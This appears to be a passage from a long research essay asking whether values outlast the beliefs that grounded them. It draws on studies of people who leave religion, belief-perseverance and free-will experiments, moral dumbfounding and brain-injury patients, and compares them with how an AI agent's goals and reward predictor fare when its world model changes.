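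### Beliefs that leavers would rather lose

Some of the beliefs that people retain after leaving a religion are ones they would not choose to keep. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered study of 925 people in the United States and Britain that measured negative religious beliefs, such as belief in hell and the devil. *Can't Escape Hell* (Casper, Swanson and colleagues, 2023), a poster on the same study, gives average scores of 3.42 for believers, 2.07 for leavers and 1.87 for people who were never religious.

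The leavers' score is closer to that of the never religious than to that of believers. Leavers differ from the never religious by 0.20, which is about 13 per cent of the gap between believers and the never religious and a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals in a group vary). With nearly 300 leavers, even this small difference is statistically significant (p = .028). Religious identity explains 35 per cent of the variation in these beliefs, but almost all of that comes from the difference between believers and everyone else.

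The little belief that remained was odd, because some leavers who no longer believed in God still had some belief in hell or the devil. People with more of these beliefs were also more superstitious and more likely to see patterns where there were none. They were more likely to do things that religions forbid, so a leftover belief in hell does not seem to have restrained them much.

*The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* describes how this can feel. The teenagers' anxiety peaked as they began to leave, partly from fear of divine punishment and partly from fear of rejection by other people. It was strongest in those for whom religion had been central, and it gave way to indifference over time. A girl who fears punishment by a God she has begun to doubt still has a fear that came from her earlier belief. This is closer to what the wiki's contributors feared, that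 an AI system's old goals might outlast the world model they were made for, than to a person sensibly reworking her values.

### What leavers were like before they left

A survey that questions everyone once cannot distinguish people who have changed from people who were always different. Suppose that believers who will stay in their religion rate tradition at 5, believers who will leave rate it at 4, and people who were never religious rate it at 3. If leaving changes nothing, a later survey will find the same ratings of 5, 4 and 3. It would also find them if the leavers had once rated tradition at 5 and their attachment to it had partly faded.

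Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, describes a study in which Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues began questioning Chinese Protestants before any of them left the religion. More than 600 people completed the same questionnaires six times over three years, and 188 of them stopped calling themselves Protestants at some point. About 82 per cent of the 188 said they were now non-believers. At the start of the study, the people who would later leave already valued conformity, tradition and benevolence less than those who would stay, cared more about self-direction, hedonism and power, and trusted others less. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, conclude that changes in beliefs and values may have begun long before people left.

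Selection probably does not explain everything. In a Chinese sample of 3,248 people, having a religion predicted valuing tradition more, and self-direction and hedonism less, about three years later. But the same problem arises with people who join a religion as with those who leave. Young Americans in Schwadel's panel who grew up without a religion and then joined one cared even more about security than those who had always belonged. Schwadel told Gayman he could not tell whether they had learned this from their new religion or had joined because they already cared about security.

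Hui's result also makes it hard to say when a loss of belief happened. Another group of researchers followed 450 people who left a religion and found that their religious beliefs and practices declined before, during and after they left. The coin robot's owner would have noticed its upgrade at once, but a person whose faith fades over several years has time to find other reasons for what she does. By the time she says she is no longer religious, little of what she does may still depend on her faith.

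### What people report and what they do

Most of these studies rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and religious people may describe themselves more generously than they act. The best estimate of the difference comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 701 results from 237 samples, with 811,663 participants. The correlation between religiosity and prosociality (a disposition to help others) was .13 overall, .15 when participants reported on their own helpfulness, and .06 when researchers measured helpful behaviour directly. A correlation of .15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people, and one of .06 for less than half of one per cent.

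The psychologists offer three interpretations. Laboratory tests may miss much of what religious people do for others. Religious people may overrate their own helpfulness. Or people who like to see themselves in a good light may be more likely to call themselves both religious and helpful. The last two would also weaken the evidence for residue. If a man who grew up in a church that praised generosity still calls himself generous at forty, what has survived is partly a habit of describing himself that way.

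Experiments with money have found equally small differences. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. *Divine Prosociality*, a review of 39 such experiments, reports that believers give only slightly more than other people. If leavers fall between believers and the never religious, they would differ from the never religious by even less, so a study would need a very large sample to detect the difference.

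Researchers in Spain looked for such a difference with 766 people, who played the dictator game and two related games. *Religious Pro-Sociality?* reports that people without a religion, about 30 per cent of the sample, gave less than members of the established religions. Among these non-religious people, the researchers found no difference in generosity between those with a religious past and those without. They concluded that recent events in a person's life may matter more than early education. But this comparison included only around 230 people, too few to rule out a small lasting effect of past religion.

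*Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster on 1,304 American adults, also failed to find a residue of religion. It used a questionnaire about cooperative morality, which covers family duty, bravery and deference to authority. Believers, leavers and people who were never religious did not differ significantly on any part of it. If people who were never religious care as much about their families as believers do, leavers' commitment to their families can't show whether religion has lasting effects. Van Tongeren is an author of most of the studies that report a residue, and the finding would be easier to trust if other teams reported it more often.

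### Leaving a label and losing a belief

Most of the surveys record whether people call themselves religious rather than what they believe. Pew Research Center (2024) found that most Americans without a religion believe in God or another higher power, although very few attend services regularly. Some people leave because they disagree with their church. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here’s how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, Van Tongeren says that some Americans stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election but may still believe in God. People who leave a religion but still believe have changed their affiliation without revising their world model. If they keep their morals, it may be because they still hold the belief behind them.

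The religious label people choose is also unstable. McDonald's *Religious Switchers* studied New Zealanders who answered the same questions three years apart. Six per cent of those who had first named a religion later chose "No Religion", while 15 per cent of those who had first chosen "No Religion" later named one. Some of these people had probably converted, but others may just have been unsure which box to tick. In the large volunteering study, also from New Zealand, anyone who ticked a different box but whose beliefs had not changed would have gone on volunteering as before, and the researchers would have counted this as a residue.

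Belief in God does seem to make a difference among people without a religion. *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) reports Schwadel's finding that those who believe in God are far more likely than those who don't to share the policy preferences of religious people. This may help explain why American leavers valued tradition and conformity more than Belgian leavers did, since many of the Americans may still have believed in God, while everyone in the Belgian group said they did not. Researchers who study leavers' charitable giving have begun to treat beliefs, values and practices as separate dimensions, as in *Dimensions of Religiosity, Religious Residue, and the Philanthropy of the Formerly Religious* (2026).

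Even the Belgian definition can include people who never believed in God, because a religious education does not guarantee belief. Only 20 per cent of the leavers in the 2026 poster said they had once been deeply committed to their religion. Some may have played down a faith they now find embarrassing, but if the figure is roughly right, four out of five leavers in such surveys had little faith to lose. The deeply committed are the more informative cases, but surveys average their answers with those of people who went to church because their parents took them.

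The never religious are not a perfect comparison group either, since they grew up in societies that religion helped to shape. Macquarie University's *New research shows religion lingers among nonbelievers in largely secular societies* describes an experiment that uses the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad. Participants rated a newspaper article's effect on its readers' beliefs as more intentional when it made readers atheists than when it made them believe in God, and atheist participants showed the same pattern. The researchers take this to mean that even atheists intuitively think of religious belief as good. If so, the never religious have also absorbed some of religion's influence, and comparing leavers with them understates how much of that influence leavers keep.

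### Comparing the results with the prediction

The prediction that a commitment survives if it has a second support is too easy to confirm afterwards, because whenever a leaver keeps a value, we can usually think of something else that might have supported it. We can avoid this by using the ratings of people who were never religious to estimate how much support a value has without religion. If supports add up, leavers should then end up at about the same level as the never religious, whether that level is high or low.

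The Belgian averages come close to this. People who were never religious rate tradition at 2.25 and benevolence at 5.12, and leavers rate both 0.11 points higher. Leavers gave up most of the believers' attachment to tradition and kept nearly all of their benevolence. The cooperative morality results also fit, because all three groups gave similar answers.

People change more slowly than an agent that calculates the value of each act. Such an agent loses the 100 points for God's command as soon as its model no longer includes God, whereas the morals of Americans who left a religion seem to have moved towards those of the never religious over years. Their belief may have faded slowly, and habits and company may have taken its place. In one set of experiments with 2,214 participants, leavers were willing to pay more for religious products than the never religious were. Religious rituals and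 time spent with religious people statistically accounted for the difference, so the community may matter as much as the belief.

Treating a person's goals as a sum of terms does not predict that people who left a religion are more liberal than people who never had one. If the two groups differ only in that leavers once had an extra term, deleting that term should make them alike. To explain the difference, we would have to add a new term for something leavers acquired while leaving, such as a grievance against their old church. Losing a belief can therefore give a person new goals as well as remove old ones.

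The surveys also provide little evidence about whether a surviving commitment has weakened, as the commitment to helping did in the fasting example. Giving away part of a survey payment or a few extra minutes is a small sacrifice, and a leaver whose commitment has become much weaker might still make it. To find out, researchers would need to ask believers why they help and how much they would sacrifice to do it, then ask the same people again after some have stopped believing.

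## Laboratory experiments that weaken a belief or remove its support

The survey researchers had to wait for people to leave a religion, and often could not tell whether the leavers had been different all along. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who will lose a belief or the evidence for it. Nobody can do that with a person's faith, so the experiments use smaller things, such as an opinion the researchers supplied a few minutes earlier, a belief in free will, or the reasons someone gives for a moral judgment. How much we can learn from each experiment depends on how much of the belief it removed.

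### Keeping a conclusion after its evidence has gone

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told some of them that they had done well and others that they had done badly, and later explained that they had decided the scores in advance and at random. The participants understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

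Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. Pride does not fully explain it, because in the second experiment students who had only watched and overheard the test also kept their impressions of the person who took it. The participants' false views of themselves mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions outlast their evidence.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tried the same thing with a general belief about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to questions about taking risks. For half the students, the successful man was the bold one, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The researchers then told some of the students that the files were invented, that other students had received the opposite story, and that the researchers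 themselves did not know how risk-taking and success were related.

In the first experiment, every student who read the files also wrote an explanation of the pattern. Learning that the files were fictitious weakened these students' beliefs only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The second experiment tested whether writing the explanation mattered. The students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to five new questions. The table shows the difference in percentage points, and a positive number means that the students expected good firefighters to take more risks than bad ones. Each average comes from ten students.

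| Condition | Files in which the bold man succeeded | Files in which the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the files were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Learning the truth removed about 55 per cent of the difference the files had made among students who had not written an explanation, but only about 16 per cent among those who had. On one of two other measures, the effect of writing an explanation went the same way but was not significant by itself.

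The students' explanations seem to have replaced the files as support for the belief. A student who had read about a bold success might write that a good firefighter braves the flames to save people while a timid one stands by. A student who had read the opposite might write that a good firefighter weighs the risks while a rash one endangers everyone. Both accounts are plausible, and neither depends on the files. Some students wrote only that the files fitted the pattern, and in the first experiment they gave up the belief more readily. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, which used the same firefighter material, proposes that what a person believes depends on which causal arguments come to mind most easily.

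The students may have had reason to keep their view. Anderson and colleagues point out that even an invented case can draw attention to a real mechanism or remind someone of genuine evidence she had neglected. But the files had led two groups of similar students to opposite conclusions about whether bold firefighters are better or worse than cautious ones, and both groups could not be right.

If we had asked a student early in the session why she thought bold firefighters do better, she would probably have pointed to the files. By the end, her belief no longer depended on them. Something similar could happen to a moral rule. A boy who learns that God forbids lying may notice over the years that liars lose their friends, and he can keep that explanation if he loses his faith. In the fasting example, the equivalent would be a welfare term that the agent itself had added to the formula.

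However, the students lost only their evidence for the belief, and nobody told them it was false. They were like a believer who learns that a favourite proof of God's existence is invalid. She can go on believing for other reasons, and her world model still contains God. Someone who concludes that there is no God loses much more. The students also never had to act on their belief beyond filling in a questionnaire, so the experiments are about opinions rather than commitments.

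### Weakening belief in free will

Experimenters have tried to change people's beliefs about free will, and Ngo lists such a change as a big ontological shift. Some philosophers have argued that morality would collapse if people stopped believing in free will, while others have argued that people would become kinder because they would stop thinking that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reports two experiments on cheating. In one, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that argued against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. They then did arithmetic problems on a computer with a fault that let them see the answers. In the other experiment, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will, and later paid themselves for their correct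 answers on a test. In both experiments, people who had read the material against free will believed in free will less and cheated more. Vohs and Schooler worried that a belief in determinism might be "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes".

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found in 2015 that arguments against free will had no effect on cheating, possibly because Crick's passage is hard to follow and the questionnaire about free will was unreliable. *Many Labs 5*, a preregistered replication, tested this explanation by randomly assigning 621 people to a close copy of the Crick experiment or to a version with a clearer text and a better questionnaire. Neither version changed how much people believed in free will or how much they cheated. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and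 colleagues ran five studies with 2,499 participants in total, four of them preregistered, and called their attempts to replicate the original results "largely unsuccessful". They suspect that belief in free will is harder to change than earlier work implied, and that its link with cheating is less consistent.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. The team included Schooler, who had helped run the original studies. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, to measure how much the texts, statements and videos changed belief.

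| Experiments included | Change in belief in free will (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.29 |
| Published | −0.51 |
| Unpublished | −0.23 |
| Used Crick's passage | −0.17 |
| Measured belief immediately | −0.38 |
| Measured belief after another task | −0.21 |

These are small changes. With a g of −0.29, a randomly chosen person who has read an argument against free will believes in it less than a randomly chosen person who has not about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the argument had no effect. For Crick's passage, the figure is about 55 per cent. Combining a text with statements had a much larger effect, −0.79, but only eight experiments did so, and they always compared these participants with people who had read arguments for free will, which widens the difference. Effects were smaller in experiments that measured belief later in the session. Genschow and colleagues suggest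 that the texts may temporarily put people in a certain frame of mind without changing what they believe.

The meta-analysis found no evidence that manipulating belief in free will affected behavior or attitudes. Nautilus, a science magazine, concluded that believing or disbelieving in free will does not seem to affect how individuals behave in any way we might care about. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments had little chance of detecting an effect of ordinary size.

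Suppose that weakening a person's belief in free will by one standard deviation increases cheating by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a substantial effect in psychology. The average manipulation weakens belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so it would increase cheating by about 0.09. An experiment would need roughly 4,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, or about 12,000 if it used Crick's passage, which weakens belief less. The largest of the studies by Nadelhoffer and colleagues had 982. If cheating instead increased by a full standard deviation for each standard deviation of weakened belief, about 370 participants would be enough with an average manipulation. The failed replications count against the idea that honesty depends heavily on belief in free will, provided that they weakened the belief at all, but they do not rule out a moderate dependence.

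Even a perfectly precise experiment would have a second problem. The agent that fasts only because God commands it keeps fasting until it is almost sure there is no God, so an experimenter who lowered its belief from 90 to 80 per cent would see no change in its conduct. A null result after a small change in belief therefore cannot distinguish this agent from one whose commitment had nothing to do with the belief.

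The participants also have no time to adjust. Someone tested ten minutes after reading Crick has only old habits to rely on. People who leave a religion may spend years working out what follows from their loss of belief, and may lose friends and routines too. Training can change what a language model treats as true much more thoroughly than a page of argument changes a student's mind, so experiments on models may test the link between belief and conduct more directly.

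Free will is also probably not a grounding belief for honesty. People asked why they don't cheat are more likely to say that cheating is unfair than that they have free will. Free will matters more to whether we can blame them if they do cheat. Many people also see no conflict between free will and determinism, according to research that Genschow and colleagues review. Such a person could accept every argument in Crick's passage about the brain and still hold herself responsible for what she does.

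The texts may have changed other beliefs too. On one widely used questionnaire, they reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by 0.29, and belief in free will by 0.25. This matters because belief in dualism may be more closely related than belief in free will to how people treat one another. In 2009 Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who believed less in free will were less willing to help. The August 2026 version of FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later test of this, a 2023 paper by Genschow, which is classed as successful. Genschow again found that belief in free will went along with willingness to help, but belief in dualism predicted it best, as his title states. This was a correlation, so it does not show that losing either belief would make people less helpful.

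### Keeping a judgment after losing the argument

In a third kind of experiment, researchers challenge a person's reasons for a belief without trying to change her picture of the world. For *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) read stories to 31 students at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked whether this was all right and then argued with anyone who objected. If a student mentioned the risk of inbreeding, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. If a student said the siblings would be hurt, the interviewer replied that in the story they were not.

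At first, 20 per cent of the students said that what the brother and sister did was all right. By the end it was 32 per cent, which means about four people changed their minds. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without reasons to support it. Some of the students were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others were quite comfortable. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

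Butterfill's *Moral Dumbfounding* describes an experiment in which Haidt and Björklund had people do a mental task while defending their judgments. The task made them more dumbfounded, but it did not change their judgments or make them easier to persuade. If reasoning had been producing the judgments, interfering with it should have affected them.

If Haidt is right, most believers who say they don't steal because God forbids it would have judged stealing wrong anyway. That would help explain why so much morality survives the loss of religion, and we could learn little from its survival about an AI system's written goal.

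However, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Limerick, notes that direct evidence for dumbfounding had rested on this single study. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had reasons all along, because they never believed the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would be unharmed and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for anyone.

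Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the brother and sister did. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their mind, but the average number of reasons the disapproving students chose from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the option that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They were dumbfounded by the usual signs, but when the researchers asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

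When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Students also dropped reasons that had nothing to do with harm. Of the ten who had said that incest broke a moral rule, seven later said they had no strong reason, although the interviewer had said nothing against the rule. The interview hardly changed what the students believed, though it did change what they were willing to say.

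In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. They surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. Only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun was wrong only if it harmed someone. The researchers interviewed the four of these who had disapproved of the act. One dropped her judgment when she saw the conflict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth kept both his judgment and the principle but could not reconcile them. Royzman and colleagues conclude that one of the 53 students was truly dumbfounded.

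That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than it may be, since 39 of the 53 had a reason to disapprove and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. Of the 14 who had no reason to disapprove, 4 (29 per cent) disapproved anyway. Going by the study's overall figures, 32 of the other 39 (82 per cent) disapproved. Judgments were closely linked to reasons, and disgust added little. Once the researchers took into account whether students believed the relationship would be unharmed, disgust at the story no longer significantly predicted their judgment.

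This comparison does not show that the students' judgments depended on their reasons. The students gave their judgments four weeks before the researchers asked them about harm, and people who think an act is wrong may conclude from that alone that it must hurt someone. Royzman and colleagues allow for this possibility, and cite work by Gray and others in which people quickly and automatically saw harm in acts they judged wrong. A belief formed this way would be poor support for the judgment, because it came from the judgment in the first place.

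An experimenter could separate the two by changing what people really believe about harm, not only what they say, and then asking for their judgment again. The interviewer's arguments did not change those beliefs, and Crick's passage likewise persuaded few people to give up their belief in free will. Only one student both accepted that she had no reason and reconsidered, and she changed her judgment.

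## Brain injury and reward learning: how far feeling keeps a value in place

Most of the students who ran out of reasons for condemning the brother and sister still condemned them. A feeling may have kept that judgment in place, and feelings may do the same for the values of former believers. Guilt and the pleasure of being thanked continue to reinforce a man's kindness after he stops believing in God, so he can stay kind without the theology. On a stronger version of this claim, people mainly pursue feelings such as being loved, safe or competent, and use their world models only to get more of those feelings. A change of belief would then leave most of their values unchanged.

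Some feelings depend on beliefs. A Catholic who feels guilty about eating meat on a Friday may stop feeling guilty once she decides that nobody forbade it. Feeling more plausibly keeps a value in place when it responds to something she can still perceive, such as a friend's face.

If feeling keeps people behaving well, someone who loses the feeling but keeps all her beliefs about right and wrong should start to behave badly. The closest real cases are patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

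### A man who knew the rules

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio (1994) describes a patient he calls Elliot (E.V.R. in research papers). He was a comptroller in a home-building firm, with a wife and two children, when surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged both frontal lobes. His intelligence, memory and language stayed normal. But *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts that he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and that his wife and friends abandoned him.

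Damasio's student Paul Eslinger asked Elliot whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught. Elliot answered much as the laboratory staff would have. Jeffrey Saver then gave him five harder tests, which Saver and Damasio (1991) reported in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*. One asked how a person who had broken a spouse's flower pot could prevent a quarrel, and another asked what might happen after a bank teller handed over too much money. The next two asked how someone might make friends in a new neighbourhood and how scenes in cartoons would turn out. Elliot did better than healthy people on the test about the teller and as well as they did on the other three. The last test was an interview about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Elliot reasoned at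 a level that only about one in nine middle-class American men reach by age 36.

His feelings had changed, though. Elliot described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio thought he suffered more from hearing it than Elliot did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. Damasio found the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients with this kind of damage whom he had studied by then.

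If holding a commitment means acting on it as well as stating it, Elliot had lost several that he could still state. Damasio notes that the tests were easier than life, because only the dilemmas required a choice and no one in the stories reacted to what Elliot proposed. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, Elliot added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

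The tests also presented nearly everything in words. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting other people's nonverbal expressions of emotion. Some of these patients may have behaved badly partly because they misread the people around them.

### Losses that do not teach

The first laboratory test to detect Elliot's problem was a card game, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) describe in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*. Players turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from a $100 deck earn $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties. Ten from a $50 deck earn $500 and cost $250.

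Healthy players and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain tried all the decks and gradually settled on the $50 ones. Elliot and the other patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the $100 decks. Heavy losses did affect them, because after one they avoided that deck for a few turns, as everyone did, but then they went back to it. Elliot played no better a month later, the day after that, or six months later, while healthy players improved with practice.

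Bechara and colleagues give two possible explanations. The patients may imagine future losses but fail to keep them in mind long enough to use them, or they may keep them in mind without the good or bad feeling that would make an option attractive or repellent. The second explanation is Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that bodily reactions attach values to imagined outcomes. The researchers' early results favoured this explanation or a mixture of the two. If a failure of memory or attention is responsible, Elliot's case is much weaker evidence about feeling.

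The researchers chose patients who had both the injury and a record of bad decisions, so the study also cannot show how often the injury leads to bad decisions.

### An injury before the rules were learned

The Iowa neurologists later studied two young adults whose injuries dated from infancy. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence, devoted parents and well-behaved siblings. The woman stole, lied, attacked people and was arrested several times. The man lied for no apparent reason, ran up debts and assaulted people, and neither of them showed guilt.

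Both played the card game as Elliot did. Electrical sensors on the skin can detect that healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they take a card from a risky deck. These two never did, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. They could react physically to something unpleasant when it happened, but not in anticipation of it.

Unlike Elliot, the two patients gave poor answers to moral dilemmas, treating them mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. The neurologists suggest that the injury disrupted learning from reward and punishment, so the patients never acquired the moral knowledge that people injured as adults keep. On this account, people need feeling to learn moral rules in childhood and still need it to follow them as adults.

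This evidence comes from only two people. Both also did badly on a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, so their difficulties went beyond morals. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* notes that children often recover better than adults from brain injuries but seem to recover worse when the injury is to this region, perhaps because distant parts of the brain need it to develop normally. If so, an early injury there changes much more than feeling.

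### Working for somebody else

The Iowa neurologists found that patients injured as adults rarely steal or attack anyone, and that the harm they do is mostly to themselves. Poor performance on the card task doesn't show that patients treat other people worse, but more recent experiments with larger groups have tested directly whether they do less for others.

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between resting to earn one credit and squeezing a handle hard to earn up to ten. In half the choices, the credits became money for a stranger. The 25 patients with ventromedial damage earned about 27 per cent fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people did, and about 24 per cent fewer than patients with damage elsewhere. They earned about as much for themselves as the others did,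 so they were not simply tired or apathetic.

Patients with damage near the midline helped the stranger less, but those with damage further to the side helped more than patients with injuries elsewhere did. Damage to this region therefore doesn't simply make people selfish.

Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, asked people to learn which of two symbols usually won points. Depending on the trial, the points were worth money to the player, to a stranger, or to nobody. Compared with both control groups, the 28 patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage were worse at learning for the stranger than for nobody. But on a questionnaire, they rated their own empathy about as highly as the controls did.

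In another recent study, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs of refugee children and let them choose whether to concentrate on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. They predicted that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage would avoid the feelings, but the 13 patients chose them 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for patients with other injuries and 37 per cent for healthy people. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and choosing which question to answer about a photograph takes less effort than squeezing a handle. But the result does count against the idea that these patients have simply stopped caring.

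Other results conflict more sharply. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes patients who were more willing than others to approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley to save several people, as we would expect if they felt less horror. Yet they were also more likely than others to reject an unfair share of some money, apparently out of an exaggerated reaction to unfairness. The review concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both results, and notes that the trolley was imaginary while the money was real.

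### Comparing the patients with former believers

After losing a belief, former believers keep much of their conduct and apparently their feelings. Elliot's conduct collapsed after he lost much of his feeling, even though he kept his beliefs. This contrast may suggest that feeling matters more than belief, but it does not establish that.

However, the two losses differ in size. A woman who stops believing in God still believes that theft makes people poorer and that her friends would despise her for stealing, whereas Elliot's feelings faded about almost everything. A fairer comparison would need someone who had lost only the feelings that her religion gave her, or someone who had stopped believing every fact that counts against theft. The studies include neither.

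The evidence about conduct also differs, because we know about Elliot's marriage, job and debts, but for former believers we have mostly questionnaire answers and small donations. No survey in the previous sections measured whether the former believers' feelings had stayed the same. The injuries also varied and affected more than feeling. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists reports of similar personality changes after damage to other areas, including the hypothalamus and the temporal lobes. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of studies of ventromedial damage, says that the precise mechanisms behind the patients' social problems remain unclear.

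The patients give good reason to think that knowing a rule is not enough to make a person follow it. Something close to feeling also seems necessary. But the hopeful argument about AI depends on feeling being sufficient to preserve a value after the belief that grounded it is gone. Brain injuries cannot test that, because the patients kept their beliefs.

### Motives that outlive their first reason

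A motive might also survive without the feeling or the need that first produced it. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adults' motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them. One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and, though now rich, still longs for the sea. In the same way, a woman who began visiting the sick to obey God might come to value the visits for their own sake.

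Allport's sailor no longer goes to sea for his original reason, but he may still depend on feeling. Perhaps he goes back because he enjoys the wind and the company. We could test this by removing the pleasure. If he still went, his motive would be closer to a habit.

Elliot's injury roughly tested whether long-practiced commitments become independent of feeling. He had been a reliable husband and employee for years, but he still lost his marriage and his job after the injury. If his commitments had become fully independent of feeling, they should have survived. But patients injured as adults mostly don't steal or hit people, while the two injured in infancy did both. Years of ordinary good conduct before an injury may have a lasting effect, at least on whether people follow the most basic rules.

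There is some evidence that behaviour can outlast its reward. Scheffer and colleagues mention earlier work in which patients with damage in this region had trouble taking account of how full they were and kept choosing food that should have lost its appeal. This was not a good habit, since the patients would have done better to stop.

### Reward during training and afterwards

In reinforcement learning, a program, a person or another model scores what an AI system does. Training then adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system need not be able to observe the score. Developers usually stop the scoring and freeze the weights before they release a chatbot. If the chatbot then gives someone cruel advice, nothing comparable to guilt follows, although the developers may notice and train it again.

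Like Elliot, such a chatbot can state the rules but has no feeling to remind it of them. But training acted directly on its conduct, so the conduct doesn't depend on a continuing signal in the way Elliot's seems to have. The behaviour that training produced lasts as long as the weights stay fixed. For a world-model revision, we need to know what happens to that behaviour when the weights change.

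Some agents contain a part that is more like anticipated feeling. One is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without examples of human play. Its world model compresses what it observes into an internal state, a list of numbers, and predicts how that state will change. A second component, the *reward predictor*, estimates the reward from this state. A third, the policy, chooses actions. The policy learns by practising in futures that the world model generates, where the only rewards are the predictor's estimates, so it practises the wrong thing if those estimates are wrong.

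### How a new internal state breaks a reward predictor

Suppose, in this invented example, that the coin robot's internal state for each room consists of two numbers, the coins in the room and the balls of dust. The reward is the number of coins. The reward predictor multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds the results. Training has given it the weights 1 and 0, so it counts coins and ignores dust.

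Further training then changes how the robot's world model stores the same information. The first number is now the total of coins and dust balls, and the second is the coins minus the dust balls. The new model predicts the robot's observations exactly as well as the old one, because the sum and difference determine both quantities. Nobody has retrained the reward predictor, so its weights are still 1 and 0.

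| | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 3 | 0 |
| Dust balls | 1 | 5 |
| Old internal state | 3, 1 | 0, 5 |
| New internal state | 4, 2 | 5, −5 |
| Prediction from the old state | 3 | 0 |
| Prediction from the new state | 4 | 5 |

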